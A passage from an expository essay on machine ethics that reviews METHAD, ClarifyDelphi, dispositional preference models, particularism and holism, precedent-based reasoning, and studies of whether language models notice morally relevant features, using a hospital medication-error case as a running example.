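METHAD is an experimental program that advises whether to go ahead with a medical treatment. Meier, Hein and colleagues (*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, 2022) wanted it to cover more kinds of case than the Andersons' MedEthEx, which dealt only with competent adults who refuse treatment. They identified the variables that usually come up when clinical ethics committees discuss a case and turned them into 20 inputs.

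The user first describes the patient's current health. For beneficence, the user enters how much the treatment could lengthen or improve the patient's life, how likely this is, and what would happen without it. A slider records whether the patient cares more about a longer life or a better one. For nonmaleficence, the user enters the possible losses, their likelihood, and the patient's willingness to take the risk. For autonomy, the user rates the patient's capacity to decide on four levels, from not capable to fully capable, and enters whether the patient is an adult. If the patient can't decide, the program also uses any written instructions, rated by how well they fit the decision, and the views of a representative, rated by how well that person knows the patient's wishes.

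The program then combines the answers in a *fuzzy cognitive map*, a graph in which each node has a value and each link has a positive or negative weight. METHAD's map has 21 nodes and 54 links. To update a node, the program multiplies the value of each node that influences it by the weight of the connecting link, adds up the results, and uses an S-shaped curve to turn the total into a number between 0 and 1. It repeats this across the map until the values settle. An output of at least 0.5 counts as a recommendation to treat.

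One step with invented numbers shows how much a single answer can matter. Suppose the output node has a link of +2 from a node for the treatment's benefit and a link of −4 from a node for respecting the patient's refusal. The benefit is 0.9. The patient is fully capable, so the refusal node is at 0.95, and the total is

2 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.95 = −2

A common S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns the total of −2 into an output of 0.12, a clear recommendation against treatment. If the user had rated the same patient as only marginally capable, the refusal node might be at 0.3. The total would then be 0.6 and the output 0.65, so the program would recommend treatment.

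METHAD learned its weights from 69 cases in published collections. When a collection gave no answer for a case, the team's ethicists supplied the one a clinical ethics committee would most likely give. The learning method began with random sets of weights, kept those that came closest to the ethicists' answers, and combined and altered them over many rounds.

The researchers trained METHAD on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, using three different splits. It agreed with the ethicists on 92% of the training cases and 75% of the unseen ones. On unseen cases, agreement was 92% for patients who refused treatment, 60% for futile treatment and 27% for mental health, although there were only three mental health cases. At first, METHAD tended to favour treating competent patients against their will. The researchers corrected this by adding variations of cases in which autonomy was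 decisive, which may partly explain the high score for refusals.

Agreement with ethicists doesn't show that the 20 inputs are the right ones. Someone had converted each case into those inputs before the test, leaving out any fact that didn't fit. Meier and colleagues recognise this danger. Their example is a questionnaire with no entry for a treatment's harm to quality of life. A program trained on its answers would learn to recommend treatment that adds a year of life even if the patient would spend that year in terrible pain.

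Their definition of capacity may have a similar gap. It covers whether patients can communicate a choice, understand the facts, appreciate the consequences and reason about treatment. A patient whose family bullied them into refusing could do all four. The Andersons' definition of a fully autonomous decision also required freedom from outside pressure, so it would have excluded this refusal.

### Objections to METHAD

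*METHAD*, the project web page of Meier, Hein and colleagues, lists 26 commentaries on their article. In *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, Coin and Dubljević (2022) object that several inputs are subjective, so the recommendation will vary with the person who fills in the questionnaire. This seems right, and the test against ethicists didn't measure that variation. It could be serious, since in the step above, two doctors who disagreed about the patient's capacity would get opposite advice.

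Coin and Dubljević also argue that METHAD has no neutral midpoint and is therefore biased towards treatment. An output of exactly 0.5 should be rare, but their objection is stronger for outputs such as 0.52, which the test counted as approval and which might better count as undecided. Meier and colleagues show users the number so that they can spot borderline cases. Coin and Dubljević prefer their own model, which scores the agent, the deed and the consequences separately and gives the agent a zero when information about them is missing. But if the program adds up the scores, an agent about whom nothing is known gets the same score as one whose character is neutral. A separate entry for "unknown" would avoid this and could prompt another question.

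A different objection concerns justice, the fourth of the standard principles of biomedical ethics. Meier and colleagues left it out because people and countries disagree about how to distribute care fairly. Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Justice*, call any algorithm that ignores justice unethical, because they think social, political and historical facts are inseparable from the other factors in a moral decision. They also worry that people will rely too much on such systems.

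The original article already contained part of an answer. METHAD assesses only what is right for the individual patient and leaves questions such as cost to the user, and the researchers don't intend anyone to run it unsupervised. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, their published reply separates criticism of how they developed METHAD from the broader question of whether anyone should use such systems.

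Leaving considerations of justice to the user works only if the user thinks of them. A patient might refuse dialysis because nobody can drive them to the clinic. The user would enter a refusal by a fully capable adult, and METHAD would probably recommend respecting it. The refusal may be genuine, but asking why the patient refused could lead the hospital to arrange transport. A questionnaire could include that question without its designers having to choose a theory of justice.

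### ClarifyDelphi: learning which question to ask

A fixed questionnaire has the same questions for every case, but Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *ClarifyDelphi*, trained a program to write a question for each situation. They built it around Delphi, an earlier language model that judges short descriptions of conduct as bad, ok or good. They considered a question worth asking if different answers would lead to different judgements. For someone who has offered a cup of coffee, "Who did you offer it to?" is a good question, because the answer could be a colleague or a toddler. The answer to "When did you offer it?" would rarely matter.

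Training repeats four steps:

1. The program writes a question about the situation.
2. Another model invents two answers, one that should strengthen the usual judgement and one that should weaken it.
3. A third model merges each answer with the situation, and Delphi gives the probabilities that the result is bad, ok or good.
4. The program receives a reward that is larger the more these two sets of probabilities differ.

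In symbols, for a situation s, a question q, a weakening answer a_w and a strengthening answer a_s,

r(s, q, a_w, a_s) = JSD(P_w ‖ P_s)

P_w and P_s are Delphi's probabilities after the weakening and the strengthening answer. JSD is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 (the sets are identical) to 1 (they have no outcome in common).

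As an invented example, suppose Delphi's probabilities for bad, ok and good are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) if a toddler received the coffee and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) if a colleague did. The reward for asking who received it is then about 0.45. If the two answers to a question about the time of day gave (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the reward for asking that question would be only about 0.01.

Pyatkin and colleagues tested ClarifyDelphi on 500 situations. Raters read each situation with a question, judged whether the conduct was generally ok, and reported whether they could think of an answer that would support their judgement and one that would reverse it. ClarifyDelphi scored 0.44 for questions with both kinds of answer. A simpler program that always asked a "why" question scored 0.37, and the other alternatives scored between 0.30 and 0.35. Asking why is therefore a good start, and training helped,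 but even ClarifyDelphi's questions often lacked one or both kinds of answer.

The test also shows that the reward is an imperfect guide. One of the alternatives wrote many questions and chose the one with the greatest divergence. Its questions changed Delphi's verdict more often than ClarifyDelphi's did (33% of answers against 25%), but people rated them lower, at 0.35. Some apparently changed the verdict because of quirks in Delphi's judgement. A relevant question could also go unrewarded, as a question about a visa would if Delphi's verdict didn't depend on visas.

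The reward also doesn't account for how likely each answer is. The answer to "Will anyone die because of this?" could greatly change the verdict in almost any situation, but asking the question would usually waste the user's time. A better measure would give less weight to unlikely answers, but still give them some weight when the stakes are high.

ClarifyDelphi's "why" questions were mostly about the motives of the person acting, and more rarely about the view of the person affected. This is the most worrying finding for the ward, because the patient's interest in knowing might never come up, even though the manager would get a chance to explain the silence.

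General-purpose language models have since made much of this training unnecessary. A designer can give such a model the manager's account and instruct it to find the fact that would most change its advice. The model can then write a question about that fact, list possible answers and produce advice for each. If the advice is the same for every answer, the designer can have the model drop the question. A later section covers how reliably current models identify missing facts.

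### Facts about the case and preferences of the user

Some questionnaires are meant to reveal what the user values rather than what happened. *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world* (Donati, Gozzano and colleagues, 2026) proposes a digital assistant that acts on its user's ethical preferences in everyday matters, within the limits of the law. The proposal starts from a questionnaire by Alfieri and colleagues with 13 scenarios. In one, a private park has trees with ripe fruit, the gate is open and nobody is around. The user decides whether to take a fruit and rates four reasons for the choice from 1 to 5: consequences for others, consequences for the user, social norms and personal experience.

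Donati and colleagues treat a preference as a *disposition*, a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. Their model describes the circumstances by true-or-false entries such as "private property" and "no one observing", and each action by a number for each of the four reasons. In one illustration, taking the fruit is (1, 4, 1, 3) and leaving it is (5, 2, 5, 4). If the park is public, taking the fruit becomes (1, 4, 3, 3) because it conflicts less with social norms. A disposition specifies which available action the user would choose in given circumstances, and the assistant can apply it to new situations with similar descriptions.

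Donati and colleagues propose a formal model and report no experiment of their own. They assume that people act consistently in similar situations. Boerstler and colleagues' repeated kidney surveys give some reason to doubt this. Donati and colleagues also admit that four reasons may be too few. For example, "consequences for others" would combine the effects on the nurse and the patient into one number, so a manager who cared only about the nurse could get the same profile as one who cared only about the patient.

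Such a profile might help an assistant decide whether to recommend a cheaper product or one from a more ethical supplier. It carries much less weight in the ward. If the law or the hospital's rules require a report, the manager's preference for loyalty can't override them. Even where the rules leave a choice, the profile records the preferences of the manager, the one person in the case who already has the power to decide, and it doesn't include what the manager promised.

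### An illustrative checklist for the ward

The illustrative checklist below combines ideas from these methods with questions they don't include. Nobody has tested it. The last column gives possible answers, some of which add facts not yet given in the case.

| Question for the manager | Source of the idea | An answer that would change the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Who could be affected, including people who don't know about this? | Ethical matrix | Later patients, because two drugs still have similar boxes |
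| Has the patient's condition changed since the error? | Four topics | Yes, the patient has been dizzy since Tuesday |
| What could you gain or lose, and who else could decide? | Four topics | A report may expose an old mistake of the manager's |
| What happened between you and the nurse before this, and in what order? | Added for history | The manager promised general support, a month before the error |
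| What does anyone involved need that you control? | Added for power | The nurse's contract, and through it the visa |
| What would the nurse and the patient each say that you have left out? | Added to fill the gap in ClarifyDelphi's questions | The nurse reported the similar boxes in spring, and nothing happened |
| Which of your answers are guesses? | METHAD's questions about likelihood | The manager hasn't checked the visa rules |

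If the patient is dizzy, a doctor has to know about the error today, so the manager can't wait for the contract to be sorted out. If the boxes still look alike, the manager should have the drugs stored apart at once, before deciding what to say about the nurse. Judging by the ward's timeline, a promise made before the error gives the manager little reason to stay silent.

The spring warning most changes how the nurse looks: less like a careless junior who needs protection and more like someone the hospital failed to listen to. A report that included the warning could help the nurse. The manager may not have forgotten the warning by accident, particularly if it was addressed to the manager.

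An answer can also leave the advice unchanged. If the manager and the nurse are close friends rather than casual ones, someone else should still take over the decision. A program could therefore skip further questions about the friendship once it has recorded that they are friends.

### Do checklists improve ethical analysis?

Researchers could test this directly by giving the same cases to two groups, only one of which has the checklist, and counting the relevant facts that each group finds. Neither Meier and colleagues nor Pyatkin and colleagues did this. Meier and colleagues compared recommendations with ethicists' answers. Pyatkin and colleagues asked raters to imagine possible answers to a question, but did not check whether real users gave fuller accounts or better judgements afterwards.

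Pyatkin and colleagues had a model write a question before inventing a fact that would strengthen or weaken a judgement. Its facts overlapped more with those written by people than did the facts from earlier models, which didn't write a question first. On one measure of shared wording, it scored 34.65, compared with 14.94 for an earlier model of the same type and size. This suggests that questions help a program produce relevant facts, although the new model also had different training data, and shared wording is a crude measure of relevance.

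The other result comes from their training data, for which five people each wrote a question about every situation. Two or more of them wrote exactly the same question in only 10% of situations. Some questions differed only in wording, but several people writing a checklist should still come up with more ideas than one designer.

The evidence about checklists is better in surgery, but it is mixed. A 2009 study of eight hospitals found that deaths fell by nearly half after surgical teams introduced a safety checklist, while a 2014 study of hospitals in Ontario found no significant fall. Surgical teams also have an easier task in one respect, because they can directly check items such as the patient's identity, whereas nobody can directly check whether the manager has considered everyone's interests.

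### How the answers can go wrong

Asking more questions doesn't help much if the only person answering has something to hide. It may even do harm, because a long, orderly account looks more trustworthy than a short one. Meier and colleagues let the patient help answer METHAD's questions, a sensible safeguard for treatment decisions. But in the ward example, the patient doesn't know about the error and the nurse depends on the manager. A senior colleague from another ward could speak to the nurse separately, and the program could then show where the nurse's account differs from the manager's.

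The wording of a question can suggest an answer. Pyatkin and colleagues told the people who wrote their training questions to avoid yes-or-no questions where possible, so that they wouldn't ask whether the coffee was for a child. Donati and colleagues changed "steal some" to "grab one" in the fruit scenario, and concede that other scenarios still contain loaded words such as "messy". For the ward, "What was happening on the ward at the time?" is more neutral than "Was the nurse under pressure?", which suggests an excuse to the manager. But a manager can answer an open question at length without mentioning the visa, so it is probably best to start with open questions and then ask specific ones about anything still missing.

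People also tick boxes without thinking. A busy manager can answer "yes" to "Have you considered conflicts of interest?" in a second. The question "Who else could make this decision?" takes longer because the manager has to name someone, and others can then check whether that person is independent.

Longer questionnaires make careless answers more likely. Meier and colleagues chose 20 inputs as a compromise, because more would burden users and fewer would produce generic advice. Pyatkin and colleagues stopped after three questions, partly because later ones became repetitive and less relevant. A branching questionnaire can cover more topics without becoming much longer. For instance, the question about contracts needs to appear only if the manager supervises someone involved.

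Finally, a thorough questionnaire collects private facts about people who haven't agreed to share them. The manager would be entering a patient's symptoms and a nurse's immigration status into a program that neither of them chose to use. ClarifyDelphi's basic idea partly solves this, because the program can skip a question if no plausible answer would change the advice. It can often request less detail, too. The manager could enter only that the nurse could lose something serious, without mentioning a visa, and the program could still advise that someone else should decide on the contract.

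## Can a fixed list of features ever be enough?

A designer could always add another question to the ward checklist, but has to stop somewhere. Some philosophers think that no finished list would be enough, however carefully written. They argue that a feature can count for an action in one case and against it in another, that features affect each other, and that nobody can know in advance which facts will matter.

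### Features that change direction

GenEth gives each feature a constant *polarity*, meaning that the feature always counts for an action or always counts against it. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy rejects constant polarity and defends *holism* about reasons, the view that a feature which counts for an action in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all.

Pleasure is a standard example. If a nurse enjoys talking to lonely patients, that is one more reason to do it, but if a guard enjoys frightening prisoners, the enjoyment makes the guard's conduct worse. A program with a single positive weight for pleasure would count the guard's enjoyment in the guard's favour, while one with a negative weight would count the nurse's enjoyment against the nurse.

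Dancy also defends *particularism*, the view that moral reasoning doesn't need universal principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, Ross, whose duties the Andersons adopted, accepted general principles about which duties people have but did not think it useful to look for exceptionless ones about what to do when duties conflict. Dancy goes further and doubts even the principles about which features count.

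*Generalists*, such as Brad Hooker, think that morality does rest on principles. They reply that "pleasure" is too coarse a description. On this view, pleasure that isn't sadistic always counts in favour, and the guard's pleasure is a different feature. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge add that holism doesn't rule out principles, because a principle can include the condition that reverses the polarity. One such principle is that pleasure counts for an action unless it is pleasure in someone's suffering.

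On this reply, a designer can repair the list by replacing one entry with two, but the new entries may need repair too. For example, someone who is glad that a bully finally feels remorse takes pleasure in suffering, and many people would see nothing wrong with that. The philosopher Marcello Guarini calls a list of conditions *surveyable* if it is short enough for someone to use in practical reasoning. A computer can store a much longer list than a person can keep in mind, but people still have to write it and check it.

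Dancy accepts a moderate form of holism, in which a feature can count for or against an action by default, but other features can reverse or cancel its effect. He suggests that only departures from the default need explaining. Guarini tests this idea with three versions of a story in which a large man is stuck in the only exit of a cave, with many people trapped behind him. Depending on the version, they can get out only by killing him, only by seriously injuring him, or just by asking him to push a little harder.

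Guarini concludes that killing still counts against the action, even if the lives saved outweigh it. If saving many lives cancelled the badness of killing, nothing would count against the killing, and it would resemble the polite request, but it is much more like the injury. Some people need an explanation of why killing still counts against the action, although that is its default direction, so a need for explanation can't identify a departure from the default.

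The cave case also shows why verdicts alone are poor evidence about polarity. "Permissible" is the right verdict whether the killing counts against the action but is outweighed, counts for nothing, or even counts in favour. A program that learns only from verdicts may pick the wrong one of these and then misjudge a new case.

In his half of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Garrett Cullity argues that polarity is constant for some features but not for others. If he is right, a designer could fix the polarity of a feature such as killing and attach conditions only to features such as pleasure.

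### Features that interact

In 1988 the philosopher Shelly Kagan described what he called the *additive fallacy*. Philosophers often test whether a feature matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that feature. If the verdict is the same in both, they conclude that the feature never matters. This follows only if each feature adds a fixed amount, regardless of the other features. Similarly, if changing a stranger into a friend has no effect on a language model's verdict in one story, friendship may still affect its verdict in others.

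Consent is a clear case of interaction. Suppose that punching someone who hasn't agreed to it scores −5, while a punch in a boxing match scores 0 because both boxers agreed. Agreeing to a match that is later cancelled also scores 0. A program that adds fixed contributions has to give the punch −5 and consent 0, so it scores the punch in the boxing match −5. Giving consent +5 would correct this, but then agreeing to the cancelled match would score +5.

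The obvious solution is to let features interact, but this quickly increases how many numbers a program needs. The table shows how many it needs for ten yes-or-no features, including one for a case in which all ten are absent.

| What the program allows | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| A fixed contribution from each feature | 11 |
| The same, plus an adjustment for every pair | 56 |
| Every possible interaction | 1,024 |

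With 1,024 independent values, the program can use each case only to judge cases with exactly the same combination of features. Guarini makes a similar objection to extreme forms of holism. If features had no default tendencies, people would have to store each case separately and could not use old cases to judge new ones. So total flexibility isn't a good answer to Kagan, even with enough computer memory to store every value.

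A designer can instead allow only the interactions they have some reason to expect. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, do this with facts that change the weight of a reason without being reasons themselves. An *amplifier* increases the weight, an *attenuator* reduces it, and an *undercutter* removes it.

In their example, someone has promised his mother that he will eat a piece of cake, and his hungry niece is watching. The promise and his own pleasure each count 2 points toward eating it. The niece's hunger counts 3 points toward giving her the cake and her pleasure counts 2, but she stole a toy earlier, which subtracts 3. Eating the cake wins by 4 to 2. Then his mother releases him from the promise, which undercuts it, and eating drops to 2. The niece also regrets the theft, which reduces its weight from 3 to 1, so giving her the cake rises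 to 4. The verdict changes, although neither the release nor the regret is itself a reason to give her the cake.

Alcaraz and colleagues tested whether a program could learn such weights from verdicts. After training on 200 cases, it found the right options in 300 others about 90% of the time with 50 considerations and more than 80% of the time with 100. This is a good result for the arithmetic, but the researchers had generated the cases by computer from weights they already knew. They also told the program which considerations existed and which ones modified which. Their modifiers can reduce a reason to nothing but can't reverse it, so the guard's pleasure would still need its own entry.

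### Facts that nobody thought to list

A better formula can help a program handle features that change polarity or interact, but it can't account for a fact that isn't on the program's list. In *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009), the philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons connect this difficulty to the *frame problem* in artificial intelligence, which they note is sometimes called the relevance problem. A program that reasons from stored rules has to find the few facts that are relevant to its question. Checking every fact would take too long, and a rule for skipping the irrelevant ones would have to anticipate how any fact might become relevant.

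The colour of a drug's packaging normally has nothing to do with whether a manager should report a nurse, but in the ward it may matter a great deal, because the nurse confused two drugs in similar boxes. Almost any fact could become relevant in a similar way, so a complete list of potentially relevant facts would have to include almost everything.

Horgan and Timmons argue that general principles without exceptions probably can't capture all of morality, and that people can master morality without them. This is mainly a problem for programs that follow explicit rules. It leaves open the possibility that a machine could notice the relevant facts, since people do so at least some of the time. The next section covers how well language models manage without a list.

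Singh (2022) ran into the relevance problem while building the program described in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, which applies Kant's test. The program's input is a *maxim* with three parts, which are circumstances, an act and a goal. An example is: "When short of money, I will borrow on a false promise of repayment, to get cash easily." The program prohibits a maxim if everyone acting on it would defeat its goal. This maxim fails because if everyone short of money made false promises, lenders would stop believing them and nobody would get the money.

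The maxim "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy ..." passes because few people have that name, so lenders would go on trusting borrowers. Singh's program rejects circumstances that already contain the act or the goal, but a name contains neither. To exclude the name, the program would need a definition of morally relevant circumstances, which it doesn't have.

Kant's test can also forbid something harmless if the wrong circumstance is chosen. Some critics say that the test forbids a man to marry a man, because human reproduction would stop if all men did so. Singh notes that Kantians answer by changing the circumstance from "when I am a man" to "when I love a man". The maxim then passes, although the wedding is the same. Singh calls deciding which circumstances are relevant "a central challenge in Kantian ethics" and suggests that future programs might use rules of thumb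 or machine learning to do it. The program passes all eight of Singh's tests of faithfulness to Kant, but none of them covers this choice.

A designer can avoid much of the relevance problem by narrowing the task. MedEthEx covers a dilemma with only 18 possible cases, and a fixed list may be enough for a program like that if staff send it only suitable cases. Staff still have to recognise an unsuitable case, such as one where a patient refuses treatment because a relative threatened them. That is easier than listing every relevant fact in advance, because they only have to suspect that something is missing. Human advisers miss facts too, so an imperfect list could still be enough if using it led to fewer serious mistakes than working without it.

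### A network without stated principles

Dancy has suggested that artificial neural networks might show how people learn right from wrong without principles. A *neural network* is a program that learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between simple units. Guarini trained one to classify short moral cases as permissible or impermissible, without giving it any moral rules.

In each case, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die. There are six possible motives and eight possible consequences. The network reads a case one phrase at a time and copies the state of its 24 internal units into a working memory before reading the next. It learned much faster when it had to classify each case as the phrases arrived than when it gave a verdict only at the end.

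Guarini used 59 training cases and 267 test cases in the version he analysed most closely. Some of the cases resemble a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which a person wakes up connected to a violinist who will die if the person disconnects. The network trained on four cases of allowing someone to die to escape an imposed burden, all labelled permissible, and four of killing for the same purpose, all labelled impermissible. It then gave all 33 test cases of each kind the same label as the training cases of that kind.

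Guarini then tested what each feature contributed. The network classified "Jack kills Jill" alone as impermissible. When he replaced the act with an input absent from the network's training but kept the escape from a burden, the network classified the case as permissible. The two features therefore seemed to have opposite effects.

The network's internal units gave more evidence. In them, a case of killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, by a measure that accounts for the spread of each group, even though the network's final answer was "impermissible". Guarini infers that killing counts against the action and escape counts for it throughout, but that the strength of each changes between the internal units and the final answer. If killing to escape counted only as an indivisible whole, it would be hard to explain why it resembles the permissible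 cases.

This supports half of Dancy's suggestion. A network can learn moral classifications without anyone stating a principle, but what this one learned looks a lot like the principles Dancy rejects, such as "killing counts against an action." An earlier paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, raises similar doubts about using networks to defend his view.

The evidence against holism is weaker than it looks, however. The network learned from verdicts that people had supplied, so if killing counts against the action in all of them, the network will learn to treat it that way. A better test would include a feature that favors some actions and counts against others, as pleasure does in kind and cruel acts. A network with internal units can learn such a reversal, but a weighted sum of separate features can't. Guarini's experiment also doesn't address the relevance problem, because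 every case drew on the same 18 phrases, and phrases such as "freedom from imposed burden" already pick out what matters.

Particularists also have to explain why anyone should trust an agent without principles. Dancy's answer, in a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ethics without Principles*, is that we can rely on people by and large to do what is right in the circumstances. A hospital can base that trust on years of experience with people. It would have to build the same confidence in a network by testing it on cases much more varied than Jack and Jill's.

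### Adding exceptions case by case

Another approach is to assume that the list will be incomplete and provide an orderly way to extend it. The philosopher John Horty developed a formal model of how courts follow *precedents*, or earlier decisions. *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto, 2023) applies the idea to machine ethics and discusses a robot childminder as a possible use.

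In this model, a *factor* is a fact that favours one side. A decided case c consists of the factors present (X), a rule giving the reason for the decision (r), and the outcome (s). The decision shows that the reason was stronger than any factors present on the losing side. Canavotto writes this as a priority ordering:

U <c V if and only if U ⊆ X and prem(r) ⊆ V

Here U is a set of factors for the losing side, V is a set for the winning side, and prem(r) is the reason given. So V has priority over U if all the factors in U were present and V includes the reason given. As Bench-Capon explains, a later judge can choose either decision if both would be consistent with past cases. If only one would be, the judge has to make that decision.

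In an invented series of cases, managers at a hospital decide whether to report harmless medication errors.

| Case | Factors for reporting | Factors against | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patient unaware | No harm | Report, because the patient is unaware |
| 2 | Patient unaware | No harm; patient asked not to hear about harmless slips | Don't report, because of the patient's request |
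| 3 | Patient unaware; boxes still look alike | No harm; patient's request | Report, because the boxes still look alike |

Case 1 establishes that {patient unaware} has priority over {no harm}, so the manager in case 2 can't stay silent just because there was no harm. But the patient's request is new in case 2, so the manager may cite it to create an exception. In case 3, the patient's being unaware is no longer a sufficient reason to report, because the request outranked it in case 2. But the similar boxes are new, so the manager may cite them to create an exception to the exception.

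Now suppose that in a fourth case the boxes are similar and the patient is unaware, and the only factor against reporting is the lack of harm. The manager has to report, because Case 1 was decided in favour of reporting on a weaker set of factors, despite the same lack of harm.

Nobody had to assign a weight or foresee the request and the boxes when deciding case 1. The program can check that each new decision fits the earlier ones, and anyone can trace an exception to the case that introduced it. But a person still has to notice a new factor before the program can use it. The record of case 1 may also be misleading, because the patient might have made the same request without anyone writing it down. In *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, Prakken examines the difference between a factor that is absent from the record and one that the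 record denies.

The model doesn't directly solve the problem holism raises, because each factor always favors the same side. Adding a factor that favors reporting can never weaken the case for reporting. Friendship would count against reporting if the manager's friend is the nurse and for it if the friend is the patient, so the designer would have to enter two factors. This is the same fix generalists use, though here people can make it when a case calls for it.

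Grouping factors under broader headings also brings back the problem of how strongly each factor applies. In *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, Canavotto and Horty defend a version in which basic facts support intermediate factors, which then support a decision. For example, one misread label or three ignored alarms could support the factor "the nurse was careless". Bench-Capon objects that the same intermediate factor can be stronger or weaker depending on the facts behind it. A precedent about carelessness over a label might then be a poor guide to the ignored alarms.

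Finally, consistency with past decisions doesn't make a decision right. If the manager in case 1 judged badly, the precedent binds later managers to the same mistake until a new factor allows a different decision. The model also leaves some choices open. The manager in case 2 could have reported the error without contradicting case 1, so two hospitals with the same first case could consistently adopt opposite rules about patients' requests.

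## Do language models notice the features that matter?

Unlike a program that follows precedents, a language model might notice a new factor unaided, because it takes the whole situation as text. The ward manager can get advice by writing a page about the past week instead of filling in a form, and the model selects the relevant features internally.

That makes selection hard to inspect. Anyone can read the scores in a MedEthEx case, but a language model represents the manager's page as a huge array of unlabeled numbers. Researchers therefore test selection indirectly, by having a model list the relevant features, searching its written reasoning for points that experts expect, or changing the text and comparing the answers. But a model may list the nurse's visa and then ignore it in its advice, or base its advice on the visa without mentioning it.

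### Right answers and the reasons for them

Julia Haas and colleagues distinguished *moral performance* from *moral competence* in *Nature* in February 2026. Co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, told the university news site UAB Reporter (2026) that a model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers and is competent if it bases those answers on the morally relevant considerations.

Suppose a model tells the ward manager to let someone else decide. This is good advice because the manager is the nurse's friend and has a say over the contract. But a model that gave the same reply to every question about reporting a colleague would look just as good here. A researcher could tell the two models apart by changing the facts. If the manager barely knows the nurse and has no say over the contract, a competent model has much less reason to hand the decision over. Its advice should stay the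 same if the only change is that the error happened on a Tuesday instead of a Monday.

Haas and colleagues want tests that vary relevant and irrelevant facts in this way. They also want tests to vary the format, because models have given different and even opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was open-ended or multiple-choice. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that answers were highly sensitive even to relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, though he allows that future ones might be.

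Noticing the relevant features is only part of competence, since a model could notice the visa and give it an absurd weight. But if a model doesn't notice those features, its good answers to familiar cases are weak evidence about how it will handle an unfamiliar one.

### Pre-highlighting

Most tests make it too easy for language models to notice the morally relevant features of a case, because the case already highlights them. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 evaluations of moral competence in language models from 2020 to mid-2025 and found that almost all used cases of this kind. Only one gave models a raw stream of information. A third of the evaluations tested how models pick out or weigh relevant features, some only indirectly. Three tested whether a model recognises that it needs more information, and ClarifyDelphi is the clearest example of these.

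Kilov and colleagues call this highlighting *pre-highlighting* and describe five ways in which authors do it:

- They keep only details whose moral importance is obvious.
- They use loaded verbs such as "steal", "lie" or "save".
- They frame the story as a dilemma, typically ending in a forced choice.
- They leave out striking but irrelevant details, such as the weather or brand names.
- They rely on the reader's assumption that anything in the story must matter.

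A version of the ward case with the morally relevant features already picked out might read, "A manager promised to support a friend who made a medication error. Should the manager report the error or keep the promise?" A tired manager might write something more like, "I have to sign off Sam's contract by March, when the visa paperwork is due too. The printer broke again on Monday. Bed six got the tablets from the other white box but seems fine. Sam still has my spare key from when we trained together."

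The words "error", "friend" and "promise" don't appear in the second version. The only obvious problem is with the printer, and a reader has to work out that someone received the wrong drug, that the two people are close and that one of them controls the other's future.

### Old cases and new ones

Kilov and colleagues ran an experiment with each kind of case. They tested six models that were current in early 2025: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3.

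The first experiment used 12 cases from four published datasets. For each case, the models listed the relevant features, weighted them, explained why each one mattered, drew a conclusion and named any further information needed. Twenty-two members of the public answered the same questions about three cases each, and the researchers kept the best human answer to each case. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

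For the second experiment, the researchers took 30 narratives from an unpublished collection. They had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language and surround the relevant features with irrelevant detail, and an independent moral philosopher picked the 12 best results. The researchers also added answers by professional philosophers. A new group of 586 people made the comparisons.

The researchers analysed the choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which Freedman and colleagues had used for kidney patients. Its estimates can be converted into the percentage of the time people would prefer a language model's answer to the public's. The table gives this percentage for identifying relevant features, where the difference from 50% was statistically significant.

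| Model | Published cases | New, cluttered cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

On the published cases, no model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks. On the new cases, three of the six models were worse at identifying features, and two of those three were also worse at weighting them. The models did as well as people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions, so the weakness was in the earlier steps, which are easier when the relevant features are highlighted in advance.

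The differences are moderate, and the human answers had an advantage because the researchers had picked the best of several. Clutter may not be the cause, because the new cases differed from the old ones in other ways too: no model could have seen them in training, their language was more neutral, and different people wrote and judged the answers. GPT-4o had also edited the cases on which it was then tested. A test that gave the same models the same cases with and without the clutter would be more convincing.

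People's preferences are also a problematic measure. In the second experiment, about 73% of the people who saw the same comparison agreed on the better answer, but with eight or nine people per comparison, random choices would produce about 64% agreement. The professional philosophers also did no better than the public. Perhaps expertise in moral philosophy doesn't help people notice what matters in everyday cases. Or perhaps the judges couldn't recognise a more perceptive answer, since someone who hasn't noticed the visa won't mark down an answer that leaves it out. In that case, their low opinion of some models is doubtful too.

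### Twenty-three thousand criteria

*MoReBench*, published in October 2025, replaces these preferences with lists of criteria written in advance. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each of 1,000 scenarios, and a second expert reviewed each list. Of the 23,018 criteria, 38.6% concern identifying the relevant considerations. The rest concern clear reasoning, logical reasoning, helpfulness and avoiding harmful advice.

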